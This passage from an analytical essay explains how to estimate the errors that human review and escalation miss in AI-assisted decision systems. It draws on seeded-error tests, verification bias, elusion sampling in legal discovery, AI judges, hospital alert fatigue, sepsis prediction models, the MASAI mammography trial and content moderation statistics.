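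Seeded errors avoid this uncertainty because the operator knows where they are. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses them to test an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers. Researchers checked the tool's 316 findings by hand and confirmed 263, but this couldn't show how many mistakes the tool had missed. So they inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the tool detected 60% of them.

An operator can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. The insurer's reviewers log 120 errors at a catch rate of 80%, which implies 120 / 0.8 = 150 errors in the queue and 30 misses. The estimate is imprecise with few seeds. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 58% to 92%, and with 80 of 100 it narrows to about 71% to 87%. At 4 minutes each, 100 seeds take 400 minutes of review, a fifth of the insurer's daily total, so it would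 make sense to spread them over several weeks. The operator must also ensure that no seed reaches a customer.

Seeds that are too easy to spot make reviewers look better than they are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The overall rate of 44% therefore depends on the mix of error sizes the researchers chose. If obvious seeds led the insurer to believe its catch rate was 95%, it would estimate about 6 misses in its queue instead of 30.

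Detection also depends on the type of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have suggested that the combined reviewers missed nothing. People may not share this weakness, since the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. An operator can reduce that problem by copying errors its own system has made, although it only knows about the ones somebody noticed.

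Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. If half the items in a test queue are wrong, reviewers will soon learn to look harder than they would in a queue where errors are rare. Seeds should therefore be uncommon, look like ordinary work and appear both early and late in a shift. The operator should also record how often reviewers reject correct outputs. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

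Finally, a reviewer may notice an error and still not act on it. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with a planted error but rarely revised their own ratings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, some trainees categorised a breast image correctly despite a wrong AI risk estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed the patient's recommended care to follow the AI. A catch rate based only on whether reviewers spotted the problem would count those cases as successes, so it should be based on the final decision.

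## How are errors in unreviewed outputs counted?

A review log can't include errors the model made confidently, because nobody checked those outputs. The insurer's reviewers log 120 errors a day, all of them in escalated claims. A manager who assumes that every other claim is correct will conclude that the model is right 98.8% of the time, when the true figure is 96%. The escalation threshold also seems to have caught every error, because all the known errors came from the review queue, but the system escalated only 150 of the 400 wrong decisions.

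### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often reserve the definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose first test was abnormal, so they rarely learn which of the other patients were ill. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

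| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, there were about 67 cases among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the scan detected only 57% of cases (67 of 117). This corrected figure is sensitive to how many cases the biopsies found among the normal scans. It would have been 77% if they had found two, and 87% if they had found one.

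The hospital can make this correction because some patients with normal scans had biopsies. The insurer has no equivalent checks on its released claims, and checking more of the escalated ones wouldn't help. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves a general version of this point for fraud detection. Without an assumption that links today's automated decisions to cases somebody has checked, the available records are compatible with an error rate of 0% or 100%.

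### The elusion test

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the released outputs, as lawyers have long done with documents. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents, and it uses keywords or software to set most of the others aside unread. Lawyers call the unread documents the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is called the elusion. In its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found it reasonable to sample the null set in a dispute over drug prices. The drug maker objected that sampling would be expensive but offered no evidence. The court also noted that lawyers commonly sampled the null set before they had machine-learning tools.

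*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a blind version of the test. An expert reads a shuffled mixture of produced and discarded documents without knowing which are which, how anyone labelled them before, or what scores the software gave them. The insurer's auditor would likewise decide each claim without seeing the model's draft or its confidence, with some escalated claims mixed in. This guards against automation bias, but each audit probably takes longer than a 4-minute review.

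Elusion can also be low when a search has failed. If 1% of the documents are relevant, a search that finds none of them has an elusion of only 1%. Similarly, a low error rate among released outputs may only mean that the model is rarely wrong. To judge the routing, the insurer also needs to know how many errors reached the queue. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well as the discarded ones. Sampling reviewed outputs would also show the insurer some of the 30 errors that its reviewers miss each day. It could also estimate that number with seeded errors.

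### What 300 audits can show

Suppose the insurer audits 300 of its 9,500 released claims and finds 3 wrong. That 1% error rate implies 95 escaped errors in total. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 275 errors. The true number in this example is 250, so an average audit of this size would find about 8 errors, and only about 4% of audits would find 3 or fewer.

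Adding the 30 errors that reviewers miss gives an estimated reliability of 98.75%, just short of the insurer's 99% target. But given the interval for released claims, reliability could be anywhere from about 97% to 99.5%, so we can't tell from the audit whether the insurer meets its target.

An audit that finds nothing still leaves room for errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

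**upper 95% bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / n, if n audits find no errors**

After 300 clean audits, the insurer could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1%. In Lijo's search model, 0.85% of drafts went into use with an error. Certifying a rate below that takes about 352 clean audits. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026). At 4 minutes each, those audits would take one person 33 working days.

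Requiring zero errors in the audit would also reject many good systems. A system whose error rate is half the permitted 0.85% would fail the 352-claim test about 77% of the time. The insurer could allow one error, but it would then need to audit about 560 claims for the same guarantee. More sophisticated procedures can reduce the number of labels only to a limited extent. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that, for a discarded pool with nothing relevant in it, the number of labels the simple clean-sample test needs is within a constant factor of the fewest any valid method could use.

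An operator who fails the test may be tempted to draw another sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that legal teams who repeat a test until they pass are more likely to stop on a sample that looks good by chance. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.85% has a 5% chance of passing the 352-claim test in a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The insurer should therefore fix the sample size beforehand or use a sequential method, which allows for repeated looks at the results.

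Legal teams often sample 2,399 documents because that number guarantees a margin of error of two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation". A two-point margin is of little use when the error rate is about 1%. The actual margin depends on how many errors the audit finds, so nobody can calculate it in advance.

Auditing takes more work as models improve. Under the rule of three, halving the error rate to be certified doubles the number of audits. Checking a model's calibration is even harder. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that the number of labels required grows with the inverse square of the error rate if the check has to become more precise as errors become rarer, so halving the rate roughly quadruples the work.

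### Sampling by confidence

A plain random sample may include few of the outputs an operator most wants to know about. Suppose the model gave 2,000 of the released claims a confidence of at least 99%. A random audit of 300 would include only about 63 of these. The insurer could instead audit 200 of the 2,000 and 100 of the other 7,500, then weight the results by the number of claims each audit represents:

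| Confidence | Released | Audited | Found wrong | Claims per audit | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% to 99% | 7,500 | 100 | 3 | 75 | 225 |

The estimated total is 245 errors. Without the weights, the 5 errors found in 300 audits would give an estimate of only 158. The weighted estimate doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated, because confidence is used only to sort the claims into groups, and the auditors sample at random within each group.

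A review costs the insurer $2 and catches 80% of errors, so by Chow's rule, reviewing the most confident group is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs more than $250. For the other group, which has a 3% error rate, the threshold is about $83. These thresholds are based on only five errors, so the insurer would want more audits before changing its routing.

Sampling one group more heavily to learn more about it makes the estimate of the total less precise. In this example, the standard error of the total is about 129 errors, compared with 87 if the insurer had sampled both groups in proportion to their size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured this effect using GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, of which it got 80.54% right. They simulated audits of 200 answers. Splitting the 200 equally among confidence bands gave a typical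 error of 4.56 percentage points, because too many of the audited answers came from bands that contained few answers. Proportional sampling reduced the error to 2.46 points, and the best possible split, which requires knowing in advance how much correctness varies within each band, reduced it to 2.41. If the insurer wants only the total, it should therefore sample in proportion to group size.

### When auditors disagree

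These calculations assume that the auditor is always right. Grossman and Cormack report that two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time. Even a low rate of auditor error matters when real errors are rare. If the insurer's auditors wrongly reject 1% of correct decisions, they will find about 3 "errors" in 300 correctly decided claims, as many as in the example.

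It helps to write down what counts as an error before the audit starts, and to have two people judge each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Grossman and Cormack suggest a majority vote of three reviewers but say that legal teams rarely use one. The second auditor also needs to see the claims that the first one passed, because rechecking only the apparent errors can lower the count but cannot raise it.

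That shortcut is itself a form of verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls it differential verification because patients with different results get different reference tests. In one study of lung scans, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the standard follow-up test, and the researchers used a different check for the remaining 74.

Some disagreements between auditors come from ambiguous rules rather than inattention. Two experts may read a policy's exclusion for gradual water damage differently, and a vote would only hide the ambiguity. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide how to treat such claims, and until then the insurer can report two totals. If both auditors reject two of the 300 claims and only one rejects a third claim, the estimate is 63 errors when counting only claims that both rejected, and 95 when counting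 claims that at least one rejected.

### Stretching an audit with AI judges

An AI judge is a model that rates another model's outputs, and it can rate all 9,500 released claims cheaply. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) criticises the common practice of relying on a judge alone after checking that it agrees with people on a convenient sample. In Kim's design, people rate a random sample of the outputs that the judge has rated. The evaluator predicts the human rating of every output from the judge's rating, then corrects the average prediction by the average gap between predicted and actual human ratings in the sample. For example, if the predictions imply 70 errors among the released claims but the predicted error rate in the sample is 0.2 percentage points too low, the correction adds 19 errors (0.2% of 9,500), which brings the estimate to 89.

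Because the human sample is random, a biased judge doesn't bias the result, although a poor one saves little work. Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number of human audits needed:

**human audits = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n − R²)**

N is the number of outputs the judge rates, n is the number of audits needed without a judge, and R² measures, from 0 to 1, how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones. In Kim's example, an evaluator who would need 200 human ratings without a judge needs only 65 if the judge rates 2,000 outputs and R² is 0.7. With the same R², the insurer could cut its audits from 300 to 92, but it would always need at least 90, however many claims the judge rated.

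An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of the released claims are wrong, and a judge flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. The judge is right 97.8% of the time, but R² is only about 0.22 because most of its flags are false alarms. The insurer would still need about 235 human audits. If it had planned for 92 because of an optimistic pilot study, its result would be only as precise as one from 118 ordinary audits.

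Choi and colleagues tested a different design that uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven. Only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit on text questions, and none did on questions with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, its judgments were right 84% of the time, yet this design would have needed about four times as many human labels as a plain audit. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. Kim's approach seems safer with a weak judge because it also uses the human ratings as direct evidence about the outputs.

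Another option is to choose carefully which outputs people label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) pick a subset on which the judge agrees with other AI models about as much as it does over the whole set. This method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to estimate a judge's agreement with people. But it doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, so it is better suited to developing a judge than to certifying an error rate. Using no human labels is riskier still. *The Verification Tax* proves that no method based only on models' own signals, including AI judges, can guarantee a good estimate of calibration in the worst case.

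### Audit time is part of reviewer burden

At 4 minutes each, 300 audits take 1,200 minutes. If the insurer ran them every day, its daily workload would rise from 2,000 minutes to 3,200, and it would need 8.9 reviewers instead of 5.6. Spreading the 300 audits over a five-day week would add only 12% to the daily workload. The resulting estimate of the weekly error rate would be about as precise as a daily estimate from 300 audits, because precision depends mostly on how many claims people audit, not on how many the system releases.

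More auditing can also reduce the total workload if it justifies releasing more outputs. Deng simulated this on historical online payments, where the system could approve payments automatically only if audits showed that no more than 2% of them were fraudulent. The total includes both the payments that went to manual review and the audits of automated ones:

| Share of payments audited | Total share reviewed by people |
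|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At 5%, there was too little evidence to automate as many payments, so more went to manual review. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved. On Deng's other datasets, the best rate was often higher, so 10% isn't a general recommendation.

Audits also go out of date. In one of Deng's examples, the system had 6,643 audits with 85 errors, enough to put an upper bound of 1.91% on the fraud rate, but the audits were 15 days old on average. Deng therefore adds an allowance for how much the rate may have changed since. When this allowance was 0.05 percentage points a day, the share of payments the system could automate fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. An insurer has even less reason to rely on old audits after installing a new model.

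### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints take none of the insurer's audit time, but they depend on somebody noticing an error and having a reason to report it. A customer whose valid claim the model rejects may well complain, while one who receives too much money probably won't. Appeals to online platforms have the same weakness. If customers' complaints reveal 40 wrong decisions among a day's released claims, the insurer knows there were at least 40 but can't tell whether there were 50 or 500. A fall in complaints could mean that there were fewer errors or that the complaints form became harder to use.

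Drug regulators face the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to calculate how common a side effect is. If a side effect never appeared in the trials, the guidance recommends using the rule of three to set an upper limit on its frequency.

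Reports are more useful for finding kinds of error that a random sample would probably miss. A fault that affects 5 of the 9,500 released claims has about a 15% chance of appearing in an audit of 300. One complaint could lead the insurer to search for similar claims and find the other four. Grossman and Cormack recommend such targeted searches alongside the random sample, particularly when the documents are rare and a lawyer can guess what they look like. The insurer must keep errors found this way out of the random sample's count, because it went looking for them.

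## What does alert fatigue in hospitals show?

For more than twenty years, hospitals have recorded how people respond to automated warnings. Their prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record and alerts the doctor to possible problems, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. Alert fatigue occurs when alerts take up so much of a doctor's time and attention that the doctor ignores important ones along with trivial ones.

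### From order to override

Suppose a doctor orders a blood thinner for a patient whose painkiller raises the risk of bleeding. The prescribing software finds the pair in its list of drug interactions and opens an alert over the order form. This alert is interruptive because the doctor must respond before continuing, whereas a passive alert is only an icon or a flag. The doctor can either accept the warning by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and prescribe the drug anyway.

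The log doesn't show why a doctor overrode an alert. The doctor may not have read the alert, may have misunderstood it, or may have clicked the wrong option when trying to cancel the order (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*). The doctor may also have understood the alert and decided that the drug's benefits outweighed the risk.

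Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about how they handle alerts. Many recognised an alert from its title or colour and dismissed it without reading the rest. They often dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. But some said that an alert they overrode within seconds had still been useful because it made them think about the risk. Response time is therefore also a doubtful measure of fatigue.

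### How often doctors override alerts

Van der Sijs and colleagues found nine studies that counted overrides, and in most of them clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The range covers drug safety alerts of all kinds, including allergies and doses as well as interactions. The table gives overall rates from the six studies that also reported how often alerts appeared:

| Study | Type of alert | Alerts per 100 orders | Overridden |
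|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2002 | Interactions, allergies | 11 | 78% |
| New York, 2002 | Doses for kidney patients | 11 | 68% |
| Boston primary care, 2003 | Interactions, allergies | 14 | 94% |
| Birmingham, 2000 | Interactions, overdoses, contraindications | 20 | 90% |
| Montreal primary care, 2004 | Seven types | 30 | 55% |
| Amsterdam, 2003 | Interactions, overdoses, duplicate orders | 36 | 90% |

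Alerts marked as serious didn't always get more attention. In Birmingham, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of minor ones, but in the Boston practices they overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts and 85% of the least serious.

Override rates are still high in later studies. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a 95% override rate at two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. More than a third of all alerts were overridden without a recorded reason.

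### Why a low override rate is a poor goal

Many overrides are correct. In two of the early studies, 36.5% and 39% of the alerts were false positives. In the New York study, doctors overrode 68% of all alerts but only 48% of the valid ones, so they were at least partly distinguishing valid alerts from invalid ones. Even a valid alert doesn't always mean the prescription should change, since there may be no better drug, or the patient may have taken the same combination safely for years. In the Boston primary care study, reviewers examined valid alerts that doctors had overridden and agreed with the doctor in 95.6% of cases.

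Reviewers were less approving in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides (68.2%) appropriate. Many of the remaining overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, so the typical provider may have done better.

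Harm after an override is also hard to interpret, because drugs can harm patients even when prescribing them was the right decision. Van der Sijs and colleagues found three studies in which between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts preceded an adverse event. Of the two studies that also judged whether the events were preventable, one found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

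Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts call for a change to the order. A perfect doctor would override the other 90. The review mentions that Bates and colleagues proposed a maximum override rate of 40%, without explanation. To meet that limit here, doctors would have to change at least 50 orders that were already right, and some of those changes could leave patients with worse treatment. A hospital could also meet the limit by switching off any alert that doctors often override, including the useful ones. The override rate, like the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, is difficult to judge without knowing how many alerts called for action.

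### The number needed to evaluate

Hospitals often describe the burden of false alarms with the number needed to evaluate, the average number of alerts that staff must check to find one true case:

**number needed to evaluate = 1 / precision**

Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have a condition. An alert with a sensitivity of 80% detects 160 of the 200 cases. If its specificity is 90%, it also wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 patients without the condition. Staff receive 1,140 alerts, of which 14% are correct, so they check about seven patients for each true case. If each check takes 5 minutes, finding one case takes about 36 minutes.

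For a rare condition, improving specificity lowers the number needed to evaluate more than improving sensitivity does. Raising sensitivity to 100% would lower the number from 7.1 to 5.9, while raising specificity to 95% would lower it to 4.1.

But the number needed to evaluate, like escalation counts, doesn't account for missed cases, so it is useful only alongside sensitivity. If the hospital raised the alert threshold until sensitivity was 20% and specificity 99%, staff would check only about 3.5 patients per true case found, but the alert would miss 160 of the 200 cases instead of 40.

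### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

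Even a correct alert adds little if doctors are already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. I think this ratio better measures what the hospital gets for its reviewers' time, although it can't show how many of the 183 would have benefited from earlier treatment.

Epic had reported better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the difference to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. Later tests support the lower figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and finds a ROC AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

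### What the second version achieved

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. They set the threshold in each health system to detect 60% of sepsis cases. At that sensitivity, precision was between 7% and 14% for the first version and between 13% and 26% for the second, so the newer model roughly halved the number of patients to evaluate.

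Two other tests ran the model silently, without showing its scores to clinicians. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used the standard version at three hospitals near Boston. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, used a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham. The table counts each hospital stay or emergency visit once:

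| Test | Version | Sensitivity | Precision | Patients to evaluate per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 33% | 12% | 8.3 |
| Michigan, 2024–25 | 2 | 60% | 13% | 7.7 |
| Oregon | 2 | 60% | 26% | 3.8 |
| Emory | 2 | 60% | 25% | 4.0 |
| MetroHealth | 2 | 60% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Tufts | 2 | 62% | 14.5% | 6.9 |
| Mass General Brigham | 2 | 82% | 11.4% | 8.7 |

With the new version, Michigan's number needed to evaluate barely improved, but sensitivity rose from 33% to 60%. Staff would therefore find far more of the sepsis cases for about the same work per case, a benefit that the number needed to evaluate does not measure. The comparison is rough, because the two Michigan tests defined sepsis differently. The newer test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score at that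 stage. These patients made up 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them, the model detected about 42% of all cases before onset.

The definition of sepsis also affects precision. At Mass General Brigham, the model's precision was 11.4% under the definition the hospitals had used to train it, but 6.8% under one based on the US government's criteria for hospital quality reporting. At the lower precision, clinicians would evaluate about 15 patients for each true case, instead of about 9.

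These figures also understate the interruptions, because the model can flag the same patient many times. When Wong and colleagues treated each score as a separate prediction of sepsis within the next 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. At Tufts, there were about six false alerts per true one when each stay was counted once, and 24 when predictions were assessed hour by hour. A hospital can use the per-stay figure to work out how many patients to put on a watchlist, but the hourly figure is closer to the work of a nurse who has to answer every alert.

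Some rival models may be more accurate. Wong and colleagues note that published results for three of them (COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch) are generally better than their own results for Epic's second version, though these come from separate studies. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised another, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that a result in the test's highest risk category multiplies the odds of sepsis by 8.3. If 2% of the tested patients had sepsis, about 14% of those in that category would have it, much as in the example above. Precision would be higher if doctors tested only patients they already suspected of having an infection.

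### Attempts to cut alerts

A few badly designed alerts can cause much of the burden. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic over six months, leaving out those for drug interactions and drug allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

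The largest source of alerts was a reminder to verify which medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the alert appeared when a doctor opened the form before the pharmacist had finished. Showing it only after the pharmacist finishes could remove most of these interruptions while keeping the check.

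Another alert asked nurses to request a suicide assessment. Staff overrode it 98% of the time, partly because an old diagnosis of depression could trigger it even if the patient had come in for something else. Deleting every alert with an override rate above 95% would remove this one, even though staff acted on it 2,711 times in the six months. The override rate doesn't measure how many of those patients needed help. Using the reason for admission as the trigger would be safer than deleting the alert.

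Alert volume can also rise without any change to the software. Overrides of a warning about infection precautions jumped in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that their technical group found no faults in the alert's logic.

The Harvard-affiliated practices had filtered out less important interaction warnings, and doctors overrode 60% of the rest. That is well below the 92% in the later hospital study, but the difference may also reflect the different settings and patients. Comparing override rates in the same practices before and after filtering would better show the filter's effect, particularly if the study also counted injuries from the interactions that no longer triggered a warning.

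Silencing repeat alerts is simpler than redesigning them. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocks further sepsis alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Total alerts fell substantially, but precision remained low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule at Tufts, the model's average ROC AUC, calculated hour by hour, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so the rule silences the model just before its warning would be useful.

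A hospital could limit this damage by letting an alert through if the patient's score rises sharply during the silent period. It would still need to check what happened to patients, because these simulations measured alerts and detection, not deaths or delayed treatment. Wong and colleagues' study wasn't designed to measure the model's effect on mortality either.

### Do more alerts mean less attention to each?

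Van der Sijs and colleagues found no dose effect (doctors paying less attention to each alert as the number of alerts increases) across the early studies. In the table of override rates, the highest rate comes from a study with 14 alerts per 100 orders and the lowest from one with 30. But a real effect could easily be hidden in six studies of different alerts in different places.

Override rates at one of the Boston hospitals rose from about 50% to 75% over five years, which is consistent with doctors becoming tired of alerts. The narrative review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) also cites a study by Slight and colleagues as evidence that overrides increase with alert volume. This relationship is an association and may not be causal.

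An association like this could arise without any loss of attention. Suppose a hospital's software shows 100 alerts a day, 30 of which require action, and a perfect doctor overrides the other 70. The hospital then adds 100 alerts about less likely problems, only 5 of which require action. The same doctor would now override 82.5% of alerts, up from 70%. I suspect hospitals usually introduce the most important warnings first, so override rates would tend to rise with volume even if doctors never tired.

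Interviews suggest that doctors come to pay less attention to alerts. Several of the junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said they had read alerts carefully at first but later dismissed them by habit. Some became more careful after making a mistake or changing roles, but the habit returned. This makes it plausible that seeing more alerts makes doctors less attentive, although 20 interviews can't show how large the effect is. A hospital could measure it by randomly assigning doctors to see more or fewer minor alerts and comparing their responses to the same serious ones.

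### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured both the work that AI saved and the cancers that screening missed. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas.

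Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one:

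| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. Radiologists made about 181 readings for each cancer found, compared with 419 in standard screening. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% met that criterion. The trial therefore shows that AI didn't cause a large increase in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced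 them.

Other programmes have reported lower workloads. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, from the UK, estimates that AI could reduce workload by up to 31% while finding 10.4% more cancers, and cites a reduction of 33.5% in a Danish region that uses AI routinely. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the detection results of MASAI and two other trials, because they were designed to answer different questions. For example, one replaced a radiologist with AI, while another gave AI support to a radiologist reading alone.

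MASAI is a good model for other evaluations because it measured both reading workload and cancers, and neither result would be enough alone. A system could reduce reading just by telling radiologists to skip half the mammograms. Counting the cancers found at screening is a partial safeguard, but that number can rise because AI finds slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a closer measure of escaped errors because they include tumours that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Some will have grown only after the screening, but randomisation should make these about equally common in both groups.

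Hernström and colleagues measured workload in readings, not minutes, so the time saved would be less than 44.2% if radiologists spent longer on each image that had the AI's marks. Their count also excludes follow-up tests for the 83 additional women recalled in the AI group.

The trial needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare, with only about 175 across both groups. An insurer could run a similar comparison much faster, because it wouldn't have to wait two years for errors to appear. It would randomly assign claims to its old and new review systems, record the minutes reviewers spent under each, and audit a random sample of the final decisions from both.

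## What does content moderation staffing show?

Social media platforms employ thousands of people to review posts, and some platforms are now replacing many of them with AI. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many reviewers they have, which languages those reviewers cover, and how often automated moderation makes mistakes.

### How filters and people divide the work

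Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, describes three kinds of automation. Rate limits stop accounts from acting suspiciously fast. Matching software looks for copies of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. AI models assess new material and typically leave it up, show it to fewer people or remove it. They also select some posts for human review, prioritizing those that are severe, spreading quickly or likely to break a rule.

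An insurer decides on every claim before releasing it, but most posts stay up without anyone looking at them. Moderation can also fail in two ways, by leaving up harmful posts or by removing legitimate ones.

In those six months, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The table gives the figures for some of the reasons, calculated from Meta's counts:

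| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically | Complaints upheld | Restored items as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |
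| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% | 3.3% |

Without spam, the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. A platform that received more spam would therefore look more automated, even if people still made most of the decisions about threats and bullying.

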